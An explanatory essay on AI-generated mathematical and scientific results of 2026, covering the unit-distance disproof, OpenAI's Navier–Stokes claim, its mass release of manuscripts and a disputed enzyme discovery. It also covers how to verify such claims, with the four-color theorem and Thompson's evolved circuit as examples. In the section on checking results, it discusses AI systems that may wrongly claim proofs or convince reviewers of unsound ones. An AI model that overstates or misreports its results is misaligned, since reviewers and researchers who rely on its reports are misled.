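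In a suitable system of this kind, an ordinary prime splits into many factors, which can be combined in many ways. If there are 10 pairs of factors and three ways to use each pair, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. These fall into a limited number of classes. If there were 100 classes, at least one would contain 591 or more combinations, since 100 classes of 590 could hold only 59,000. Each combination in that class yields a different step of length exactly 1, and a large set of points with many such steps between them has many unit distances. A theorem from the 1960s provides an endless series of systems in which the ratio of combinations to classes keeps growing.

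OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the remarks, to check the original argument because he knew the relevant number theory, and he was soon convinced. The nine then simplified it. For example, the model had used the factors of many primes, and Will Sawin noticed that one prime was enough. OpenAI brought in the reviewers, but that matters little because any specialist can now check the short proof independently. Of the results OpenAI announced in 2026, this one has the firmest outside confirmation.

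Nobody could have confirmed the result by drawing the points and counting. In the simplified proof, ε is about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, so n^(1 + ε) doesn't reach 2n until n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, has since worked on an explicit bound, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) tries to improve such bounds.

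The result and the combination of ideas were new, but most of the ideas themselves were not, and the model's paper didn't name the people who deserve credit for several of them. Other mathematicians had already used similar series of number systems to design codes and pack spheres, and had used a similar argument about classes for a different purpose. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, criticizes the paper for not properly citing closely related work. When people leave out such a citation, colleagues usually assume they came up with the idea independently, but this is harder to assume of a model that has in some sense read nearly everything.

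According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in a single attempt, and people later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the presentation. This involved much less human help than most earlier cases. But Wood points out that we can't tell from one published success how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof.

She also believes that a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample if somebody had brought them together to look for one. This is plausible but hard to test after the fact. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed, warns that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious. Sawin explains that people missed the counterexample because the natural way to generalize Erdős's method is to choose one richer number system and look at larger and larger numbers in it. Every choice of system gives the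 same bound that Erdős already had, so there is no sign that a series of systems would do better.

The nine also disagree somewhat about the importance of the result. Thomas Bloom thinks it showed that number theory is more relevant to such problems than mathematicians had suspected, but he notes that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Timothy Gowers would have recommended it to *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. But he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture instead of proving it, because he thought a proof would have required a major new idea.

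Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take up k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, since an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities (1,024 for ten bits). The hint "look for a counterexample" might count as one bit, or somewhat more here, because hardly anyone believed there was one. He speculates that this proof needs fairly few hints.

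### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that smooth flows last forever, while proving C or D, in which an outside force may push the fluid, would show that they can break down.

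OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) that an internal system proved statements C and D of the problem. In the system's proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and the solution breaks down in finite time even though the fluid's energy stays finite.

The word "smooth" is essential to this claim. Leaving out some details, the force f has to satisfy

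f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure and ν is its viscosity. Anyone could write down an incompressible flow u that reaches infinite speed and then define f as whatever the right-hand side comes to. The equation would hold, but f would normally become infinite too, and the result would be worthless. In OpenAI's construction, the terms on the right become enormous but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. Somebody checking the Lean version therefore has to make sure that its definitions require the force to stay smooth at the moment of breakdown. If they don't, the kernel would accept the worthless version just as readily.

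Even a perfect proof of C wouldn't show whether a fluid can break down with nothing pushing it, which is the question many people have in mind. On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. Hindustan Times reported that they hadn't released a data file needed to check a key step, so nobody else could fully verify the claim.

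The outside evidence for OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result is encouraging but incomplete. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the 166-page proof is technically correct, though hard to learn from. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem has "apparently been settled" and calls the evaluation "deliberately unhurried". In December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying the BBC, reported that people had not yet verified the Navier-Stokes proof with the same confidence as the Riemann proof.

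Under its rules, the institute won't consider a solution until at least two years after a qualifying outlet publishes it, and then only if mathematicians broadly accept it, so a decision before late 2028 is very unlikely. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. The institute hasn't decided about the Riemann prize either, and its president, Martin Bridson, points out that the rules predate modern AI.

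### Who did what on Navier–Stokes

OpenAI describes its own part in unusual detail. It reports that about 10,000 agents, which could run code and read a saved copy of the internet, reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

Calling the Navier–Stokes result autonomous would be misleading, even though the agents may have done nearly all of the mathematics, because people made several important decisions. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, people moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas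 from each group and pass them on to the others. The group that succeeded had received this kind of guidance.

The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the solution follows a strategy closely related to an earlier one from Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whom OpenAI's paper cites. This could affect the prize, because according to a rule that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on a social network for mathematicians, the institute may recognize earlier insights in the prize citation or recommend that their authors share the award.

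A more bitter dispute concerns unpublished work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had studied related equations for almost a year, using Claude and Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI whether its model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. Buckmaster says he was told the model hadn't looked up user data, but got no answer about training.

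OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. In its September announcement, it said it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. It has also said an internal investigation confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts couldn't have influenced the system in any way. These statements all come from the company, and an outsider would have to examine its training data and logs to settle the matter. Alpöge's employer competes with OpenAI, so both sides have commercial interests.

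OpenAI acknowledges that it began on September 1 after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had fallen, and it recognizes the pair's priority on the version of the Euler problem with an outside force. The agents solved the version without that force. Even if no draft reached the model, the rumor was useful. By Gowers's measure, learning that a famous problem is within reach is a short but valuable hint, because the team then knows where to direct its effort.

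### Too many results to check

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from the model behind its Navier–Stokes result. NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'* reports that they cover 377 problems. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors. The number of manuscripts doesn't show how many of the results are correct or new.

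Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the manuscripts are sound and that reviewers use a check that passes 95% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones.

| | Papers | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 505 | 480 | 25 |
| Unsound | 217 | 22 | 195 |
| Total | 722 | 502 | 220 |

About 22 of the 502 papers that pass would be wrong, or roughly one in 23. A mathematician who relied on ten of them, chosen at random, would have about a 36% chance of relying on at least one false result. The check would also reject 25 sound papers.

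If only 30% of the papers were sound, the same check would pass about 256 of them, and around 51 of those would be wrong. To judge how far to trust a paper that passed, an observer therefore needs some idea of how many unsound papers were checked. Companies could help by reporting every problem their systems attempted and every claimed proof that failed.

A second check with the same error rates would cut the 22 wrong papers to about two if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Two language models with similar training might well overlook the same gap, and then most of the 22 would pass again. Human reviewers are more likely to make different mistakes, but at 40 hours a paper, reading all 722 would take about 16 years of full-time work.

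Wood expects that AI will often find it easier to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one, and she doesn't think mathematicians are ready for this. Victor Wang adds that the unit-distance proof was relatively easy to verify because it was short, and that reviewers might have been less willing to check a longer one carefully. Lean considerably reduces the work of checking, but someone still has to compare each formal statement with the problem it is supposed to settle and search for earlier solutions.

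Releasing many results at once can also worsen the dispute over unpublished ideas. NDTV reports that Buckmaster told CNBC the October release had wiped out whole research programs. He suggested that reviewers may be summarizing grant proposals with language models, which would expose the ideas in them to AI companies. Ideas could leak this way, but his suggestion isn't evidence that any of the October results relied on leaked ideas.

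### Claims that depend on experiments

Biology has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic had credited Claude with helping to discover a new enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). But a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *The New York Times* (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

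These accounts don't necessarily contradict each other, because a model can make a real contribution to a project that people have already mostly completed. Repeating the experiments could show whether the enzyme system works as described, but not who discovered it. To establish that, an outsider would need the group's dated laboratory records and everything people gave Claude, to separate what it received from what it added. If the group's findings already contained the main idea, "helped discover" would be a generous description of the model's role.

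Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions connected with NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and had the original researchers judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

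The questions were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have recalled published answers, and the authors knew the questions well enough to notice a weak answer. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such agents fail, and authors may judge an answer harshly because it differs from their own. Still, the results suggest that working code and completed experiments aren't enough to establish a finding.

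### Searching for ideas that researchers would miss

Bloom explains that disproving the unit-distance conjecture took someone who was seriously trying to refute it when most people believed it, thought other number systems were worth exploring, and knew the right part of number theory. Few people fit that description. Artiles and colleagues deliberately look for such overlooked ideas by searching for combinations that make sense but that no existing group of researchers is likely to propose.

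They began with 16,068 papers about language models. A language model broke each paper's methods into short statements, and an algorithm grouped similar statements from different papers into 273 "idea atoms", each a technique or insight that recurs across the literature. The average paper contains between three and four atoms.

Two small networks then score any combination of atoms. The coherence network learned which atoms tend to appear together in real papers, so it gives a high score to a combination that resembles a plausible paper. The availability network learned to match part of a researcher's past work with the rest of it, and gives a high score to a combination close to what several researchers already do. The availability score is the median over the closest researchers, so one person with unusually broad interests can't make an idea look available to a whole community.

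The system ranks combinations by

F = (1 − β)z_C + βz_U,

where z_C is the coherence score and z_U is the unavailability score, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The researchers set β to 0.7. A combination with a coherence of 1 and an unavailability of 2 then scores 0.3 + 1.4 = 1.7, while a more conventional one with scores of 2 and 0.5 gets only 0.6 + 0.35 = 0.95. The system ranks all 3,353,896 combinations of three atoms and keeps the top 300, and a language model writes each of these up as a short proposal.

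The 300 proposed combinations were varied, amounting to about 225 effectively different ideas by one measure, compared with 57 when the researchers asked Claude for one combination at a time. Much of that difference came from how they asked, since the figure was 198 when Claude chose all 300 together. Variety alone is easy to get, because random combinations scored highest, at 250.

Ten people with postgraduate degrees each rated one idea from each of four methods. The system's ideas and Claude's both averaged 4.03, ahead of random combinations at 3.75 and Google's Gemini at 3.68. With only ten ratings per method, these differences are weak evidence that any method is better than another. Random combinations also scored fairly well, which suggests that a good writer can make almost any three techniques sound promising.

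The researchers then put the same 40 ideas through an automated pipeline that refined each one, ran small experiments and wrote a report. A language model compared the reports without being told which method each idea came from. On average, the system's reports ranked above 63% of the others, compared with 57% for Claude's, 50% for Gemini's and 30% for the random ones. To test the judge, the researchers showed ten pairs of reports to 50 people with relevant training. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. The judge is therefore reasonable by human standards, although the experts often disagreed. A convincing report on a small experiment may also be wrong.

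Artiles and colleagues also rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025 and checked whether the top 10,000 of its roughly 1.14 million combinations appeared in papers from 2025.

| Weight on unavailability (β) | Combinations found in 2025 papers | Of these, never combined before 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| Expected by chance | 21 | 12 |

Coherence is clearly a good predictor of what researchers will do next. Some weight on unavailability helps to find combinations that nobody had tried. But with a weight of 0.6, close to the 0.7 that the system uses to generate ideas, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. The researchers reply that ideas few people are in a position to have will take longer than a year to appear. This is a fair point, but it means that we can learn little from the test about the system's most unusual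 suggestions.

None of these tests measures long-term value. Publication shows that a combination was possible but not that it led anywhere, and an idea that nobody takes up might still have been worth pursuing. The system also learns only from published papers, which rarely mention failed attempts, so a combination may look neglected when several groups have tried it and given up. Artiles and colleagues say the best evidence would be whether such ideas become productive research directions, which takes years to find out. Two of them co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools, which is another reason to want independent evidence.

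## Relying on a correct result that nobody can explain

A result can pass every available check and still have no explanation. Mathematicians were working with such results long before the announcements of 2026, and engineers have built devices that work, though they can't fully explain why. People can have good grounds for relying on either, but those grounds are different for a proof and a working device.

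### The four-color theorem

Four colors are enough to color any flat map so that countries that share a stretch of border have different colors. Francis Guthrie noticed this in 1852 while coloring the counties of England, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken first proved it in 1976. According to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*, their proof took more than 1,000 hours of computer time and was the first proof of a major theorem to use a computer.

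To see how the proof works, suppose some maps need five colors, and take one with as few countries as possible. Every smaller map then needs only four. If a country on this map had just three neighbors, one could merge it into one of them, color the smaller map with four colors, and then put the country back. Its neighbors would use at most three colors, leaving a fourth for it, so the map wouldn't need five. A smallest five-color map therefore can't contain such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if a smallest five-color map can't contain it.

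The other half of the proof shows that every map contains a reducible arrangement. The proof only needs to consider maps where three countries meet at every corner, counting the surrounding sea as a country. Each country with k neighbors is given a charge of 6 − k. By Leonhard Euler's formula, the charges always add up to 12. On a map laid out like a cube, for example, each of the six countries has four neighbors and a charge of 2. Since the total is positive, at least one country has a positive charge, and therefore five or fewer neighbors. Alfred Kempe argued in 1879 that all such countries are reducible, but Percy Heawood found in 1890 that his argument fails for countries with five neighbors.

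Appel and Haken used 1,834 larger arrangements in place of the single country with five neighbors, and wrote 487 rules for moving charge between nearby countries. Moving charge leaves the total at 12, so some country still ends up with a positive charge. They showed that on the remaining maps, where every country has at least five neighbors, this happens only near one of their arrangements. A computer confirmed that the arrangements were reducible. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) notes that most of the proof is about the correctness of the rules, and that apparently nobody has done a full independent check. Appel and Haken wrote that the result dismayed some mathematicians because the computations made the proof longer than people had traditionally accepted.

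Later work has removed most of the doubt about the theorem itself. Ulrich Schmidt found an error in the procedure, and Appel and Haken published a corrected version in 1989. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas then published a new proof with only 633 arrangements and 32 rules. Lipton (2009) says in *the four color theorem* that some people consider it the first complete proof. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version that the proof assistant Coq could check from start to finish.

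Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that the result was not yet fully understood. The proofs show that every case works, but they give no single reason why they all do. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) made the cases more uniform. In the earlier proofs, many arrangements were reducible only if one swapped in a smaller arrangement, and somebody had to check that the swap was safe. The 2009 proof needs no swaps, which simplifies the checking, but it has 2,822 arrangements and doesn't bring an explanation any closer.

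### Whether a computer proof is a proof

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had read through the whole computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem and followed each step. Belief in the theorem therefore depended on the claim that carefully written programs reliably give true answers, which is a claim about the physical world. He concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem partly by experiment.

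Tymoczko illustrated this with a community of Martian mathematicians, one of whom is a genius named Simon. At first Simon proves his results in the usual way. Later he announces results that are too complicated for anyone else to follow, and the others begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that appeals to a computer have the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable than that Simon is.

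Some philosophers replied that ordinary mathematics already rests on evidence of this kind, since mathematicians trust long calculations they haven't repeated. Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that such trust doesn't make a proof experimental. Someone who remembers proving a lemma yesterday can rely on that memory today without testing its reliability, unless there is a reason to doubt it. On his view, Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because it did what they would have done by hand, but faster.

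Burge's reply works because Appel and Haken understood the program's method. It wouldn't work for a language model that merely reports that a theorem is true, because such a model is much closer to Simon. But if the model also supplies a formal proof, people can rely on a proof checker such as Lean, whose method they understand. The computer scientist John McCarthy suggested something similar for the four-color theorem in his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986). He wanted more use of the computer, and wrote that the goal should be a single run of a program that somebody has proved correct, with a proof checker to verify the proof of correctness.

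A weaker form of Tymoczko's objection still holds. Confidence in the theorem depends partly on facts about machines, because a chip can malfunction and a checker can contain a bug. Running different checkers on different computers makes an undetected error very unlikely, and long proofs by people can also contain undetected errors.

Secco and Pereira, in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, say the proof of the four color theorem was controversial mainly because it could not be done without a computer. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He thought people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the result was true.

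Thurston had learned this from his early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved one theorem after another, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field, although he believed there was plenty left to discover. He concluded that he had mostly given them answers when they wanted ways of thinking they could use themselves. In an online forum, jasonhong, who reviews computer-science papers, quoted Thurston's passage on the four-color theorem and similarly complained that when a neural network simply works better, it isn't clear what other researchers can build on.

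Mathematicians can build on an unexplained theorem to some extent. In 1993, Robertson, Seymour and Thomas used the four-color theorem to settle one case of Hadwiger's conjecture, a much broader claim about coloring networks. They needed only the fact that four colors are enough, so they could do without an explanation. An explanation would be more useful to someone guessing whether a similar claim is true for a different kind of network.

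### A short proof with no visible plan

A proof doesn't have to be long to be hard to understand. In the 1930s, Herbert Robbins asked whether three rules are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the rules allow one to reorder and regroup terms joined by "or", written ∨. The third, where ¬ means "not", is

¬(¬(x ∨ y) ∨ ¬(x ∨ ¬y)) = x.

Anyone can confirm that this holds when x and y are each true or false. Deriving the rest of Boolean algebra from the three rules is much harder, and several good mathematicians tried and failed. Steve Winker then showed that it would be enough to prove that every system obeying the rules contains two elements with a certain simple relationship, such as c ∨ d = c. In 1996, William McCune's theorem-proving program EQP proved that such elements always exist, after a search of about eight days.

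People can check EQP's proof by hand, but its formulas contain so many nested negations that a reader can confirm every line without seeing where the argument is going. Stanley Burris and Bernd Ingo Dahn each rewrote the proof in a more human form, and Louis Kauffman redrew the formulas as nested boxes to make the patterns easier to see. Their versions are easier to follow, but a reader may still wonder why anyone would think of those expressions, which EQP found by searching through a great many.

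### A circuit that worked by unknown means

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used artificial evolution to design a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

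This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided only a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip, with no clock or outside components. Many people thought it couldn't be done, because each cell responds in less than 5 billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times as long.

A string of 1,800 bits determined what the 100 cells did and how they connected. Thompson started with 50 random strings and loaded each one onto the chip. He played the resulting circuit five half-second bursts of each tone and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. He carried the best string into the next generation unchanged and made the other 49 by recombining and mutating strings, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be parents. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. By about generation 4,100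 the best circuit worked perfectly, and Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000. The experiment took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells the final circuit needed, Thompson froze them one at a time at a constant value and left them frozen if the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 of the 100. Several of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse. In one case the damage was severe, even though the frozen signal didn't go anywhere. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. He had identified parts that mattered without being able to say what they did, and Pierucci and colleagues later proposed separating these two tasks for language models.

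The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. During evolution the chip had stayed within 5 degrees of about 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output became unsteady for one of the tones. Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. However, another circuit in the final population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

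Later tests explained part of the mechanism. The circuit became completely inactive whenever the input was high, but within 200 billionths of a second after the input dropped, it responded correctly to the length of the high period. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate small chips could reproduce this. The timing therefore depended on some physical property of the original chip, possibly a slow change in stored electric charge. The unconnected cells all lay on or next to the path of signals whose delays were critical, which probably explains why freezing them impaired the circuit's performance.

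*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a successful replication of the experiment on a modern chip. The method therefore works on more than the original chip, but a newly evolved circuit might keep time in a completely different way.

### How far a proof and a test reach

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has looked at, so we don't need to test the four-color theorem on a map with 10 million countries. But the theorem assumes that each country is in one piece. Heawood showed in 1890 that some maps need 12 colors if countries can consist of two separate pieces that must have the same color. These maps don't reveal a mistake in the proof, because they don't meet its assumptions.

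Tests of a device are evidence of how it will behave only under conditions like those tested. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly in tests between about 26 and 36 °C on one part of one chip, but it did not work at 43 °C.

Even within the tested range, a clean record only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a device passes n independent trials without failing, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After 300 successful trials, the limit is 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million successful trials, or about 174 days of continuous testing at the five seconds Thompson needed to evaluate each circuit. Those trials would not help predict how the device behaves at a temperature the tests left out.

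A partial explanation can fill some of these gaps. A circuit with feedback loops might work for months and then suddenly change its behavior, which short tests would miss. In Thompson's circuit, every high half-cycle of the input returns the logic to the same stable state, so such a change is very unlikely. The researchers who analyzed the circuit concluded this without knowing where the timing came from.

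### Opacity, discovery and the demand for explanation

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to people who don't know everything about it that bears on whether they should believe its result. If their own limits make it impossible for them to know all of this, the process is essentially opaque to them. The run of Appel and Haken's program is essentially opaque because nobody could follow every step. The Robbins proof isn't, since a patient reader can know all of it, but it still doesn't explain much, so removing opacity is not enough to produce understanding.

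In her work on transparency, Kathleen Creel separates knowing an algorithm, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing how the code ran on a particular machine. For the four-color program, only the algorithm and the code matter, since any computer that works properly should give the same answer. But Thompson's circuit relies on the physics of a particular piece of silicon, so nobody can work out its behavior from its 1,800 bits alone.

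Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that a model's opacity does no harm if the model only guides discovery and people justify the result independently. In one of his examples, mathematicians trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot from others, looked at which inputs most influenced its predictions, and used this to form a conjecture. Their first version was false, but they corrected it and proved the new version without relying on the network.

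The Robbins proof fits Duede's argument well, because checking the proof doesn't depend on how EQP found it. The four-color proof fits less well, because the program supplies part of the justification, so people need a reason to trust the program. The independent justification for Thompson's circuit consists of tests, which cover a limited range. Duede's argument is convincing as long as the independent justification covers the intended use.

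Other philosophers think science also needs explanations. Michael Strevens, for example, holds that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation of it. By that standard, Appel and Haken established a fact but left part of the work undone, and Thurston would probably have agreed. This view is persuasive about the purpose of science, but it is too strict as a rule about what people may rely on. Doctors have used general anesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how they work, relying on long experience, careful doses and constant monitoring.

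An explanation would be more useful in practice for Thompson's circuit than for the four-color theorem. Knowing what sets the circuit's timing would help an engineer predict which chips and temperatures will cause trouble without testing them all, while knowing why four colors are enough wouldn't make the theorem apply to any more maps.

### When the missing piece is a concept

A proof might be hard to explain because nobody has thought of the right concept. A good enough concept might someday replace the hundreds of arrangements in the four-color proof with a short argument, though there may be no such concept. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) ask what it would take for machines to invent such concepts, and they describe two obstacles. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of creating a new concept and keeping it for reuse, rather than recombining concepts people have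 supplied. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping when its value may appear only later.

They also define a useful new concept mathematically. Take a family of tasks F. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a system can find within a fixed search budget, or infinity if it can't find one. Let L′(f) be the same length once the concept is available, and let c be the cost of defining the concept. Cao and Yang call the concept generative if it meets two conditions:

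- **Compression:** c + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f), where both sums run over all the tasks in F.
- **Feasibility:** for some tasks in F, L(f) is infinite but L′(f) is finite.

Suppose the family has twelve tasks, each with a 30-bit solution, for a total of 360 bits. A new concept adds 40 bits but shortens each solution to 25 bits. The new total is 40 + 12 × 25 = 340 bits, which is 20 fewer than before, so the concept meets the compression condition. With eight tasks, it would save only the 40 bits it adds, so it needs at least nine to reduce the total. This requirement is sensible because it excludes a concept that helps with just one problem.

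But the feasibility condition makes the compression condition trivial. If we add a thirteenth task that the system couldn't solve before and can now solve in 28 bits, the old total becomes infinite, so any finite new total is smaller. Even a 400-bit concept would pass, with a new total of 728 bits, although it would raise the total on the original twelve tasks from 360 to 700.

The compression condition is informative only if the sum includes only tasks the system can solve both before and after it gets the concept. An evaluator could then separately list the tasks the system can newly solve and any it no longer can. The system may lose some tasks because a larger vocabulary gives it more combinations to search on the same budget. A concept might be valuable only for the new tasks it makes solvable, so failing the restricted compression condition wouldn't prove it useless.

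Neither condition requires people to understand the concept, because both measure solutions in the system's own language. A concept could shorten thousands of a machine's proofs even if people could not learn it, so an observer would still need teaching experiments like the one with the chess grandmasters.

Cao and Yang describe a mild and a severe form of the verifier gap. In the mild form, researchers know what success would look like but may need years to test for it, as with a drug candidate. The severe form affects new concepts, because the tasks that would demonstrate their value may not exist yet. One of their examples is entropy, which got much of its value from theories and technologies that people developed later. They suggest that groups of exploring agents could keep apparently useless concepts for a while. This seems reasonable, but most of those concepts would probably stay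 useless, and Cao and Yang don't say how a system should choose which ones to drop.

Cao and Yang also rank systems on four levels of autonomy. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are on the second-lowest level because they search repeatedly but with a fixed language and a fixed scorer. DreamCoder, which turns recurring pieces of its programs into reusable functions, is one level higher. A system on the top level would revise both its concepts and its standards of success, and they know of no general AI system that clearly does. Even for the mathematical results of 2026, people posed the questions and set the standards of proof. If a system set its own standards, an outside observer could learn very little from a high score until somebody had judged the standard as well.

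### What to ask for before relying on a result

The evidence people should ask for depends mostly on what happens if the result is wrong. Someone who studies Thompson's circuit to learn about unusual electronics loses little if it fails, and may learn from the failure. A toy company could use the circuit in musical toys as long as it found and replaced the faulty ones. But if the circuit triggered the emergency stop on a crane, a single failure on a hot day could kill somebody.

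| Use | Verification | Range testing | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Further research** | Check the proof or repeat the experiment, because later work will inherit any mistake. | For a theorem, check that its assumptions hold in the new setting. For a device, report the tested conditions so that others don't assume more. | People can use the result without one, but an explanation would suggest what to try next. |
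| **Reversible application** | Check the result on a sample of real cases. Some errors are tolerable because people can undo them. | Test the conditions expected in normal use and keep monitoring, because a failure is reversible only if somebody notices it in time. | Optional if there is a familiar method to switch back to. |
| **Safety-critical application** | Use several independent checks, and confirm that any formal statement matches the real requirement, because one shared mistake could cause serious harm. | Test beyond the expected conditions and on many copies of the device, because people can't undo the harm from a rare failure. | Explain enough to predict which conditions cause failure and to rule out slow changes that tests would miss. Otherwise, keep the device within its tested range and add a backup that works in a different way. |
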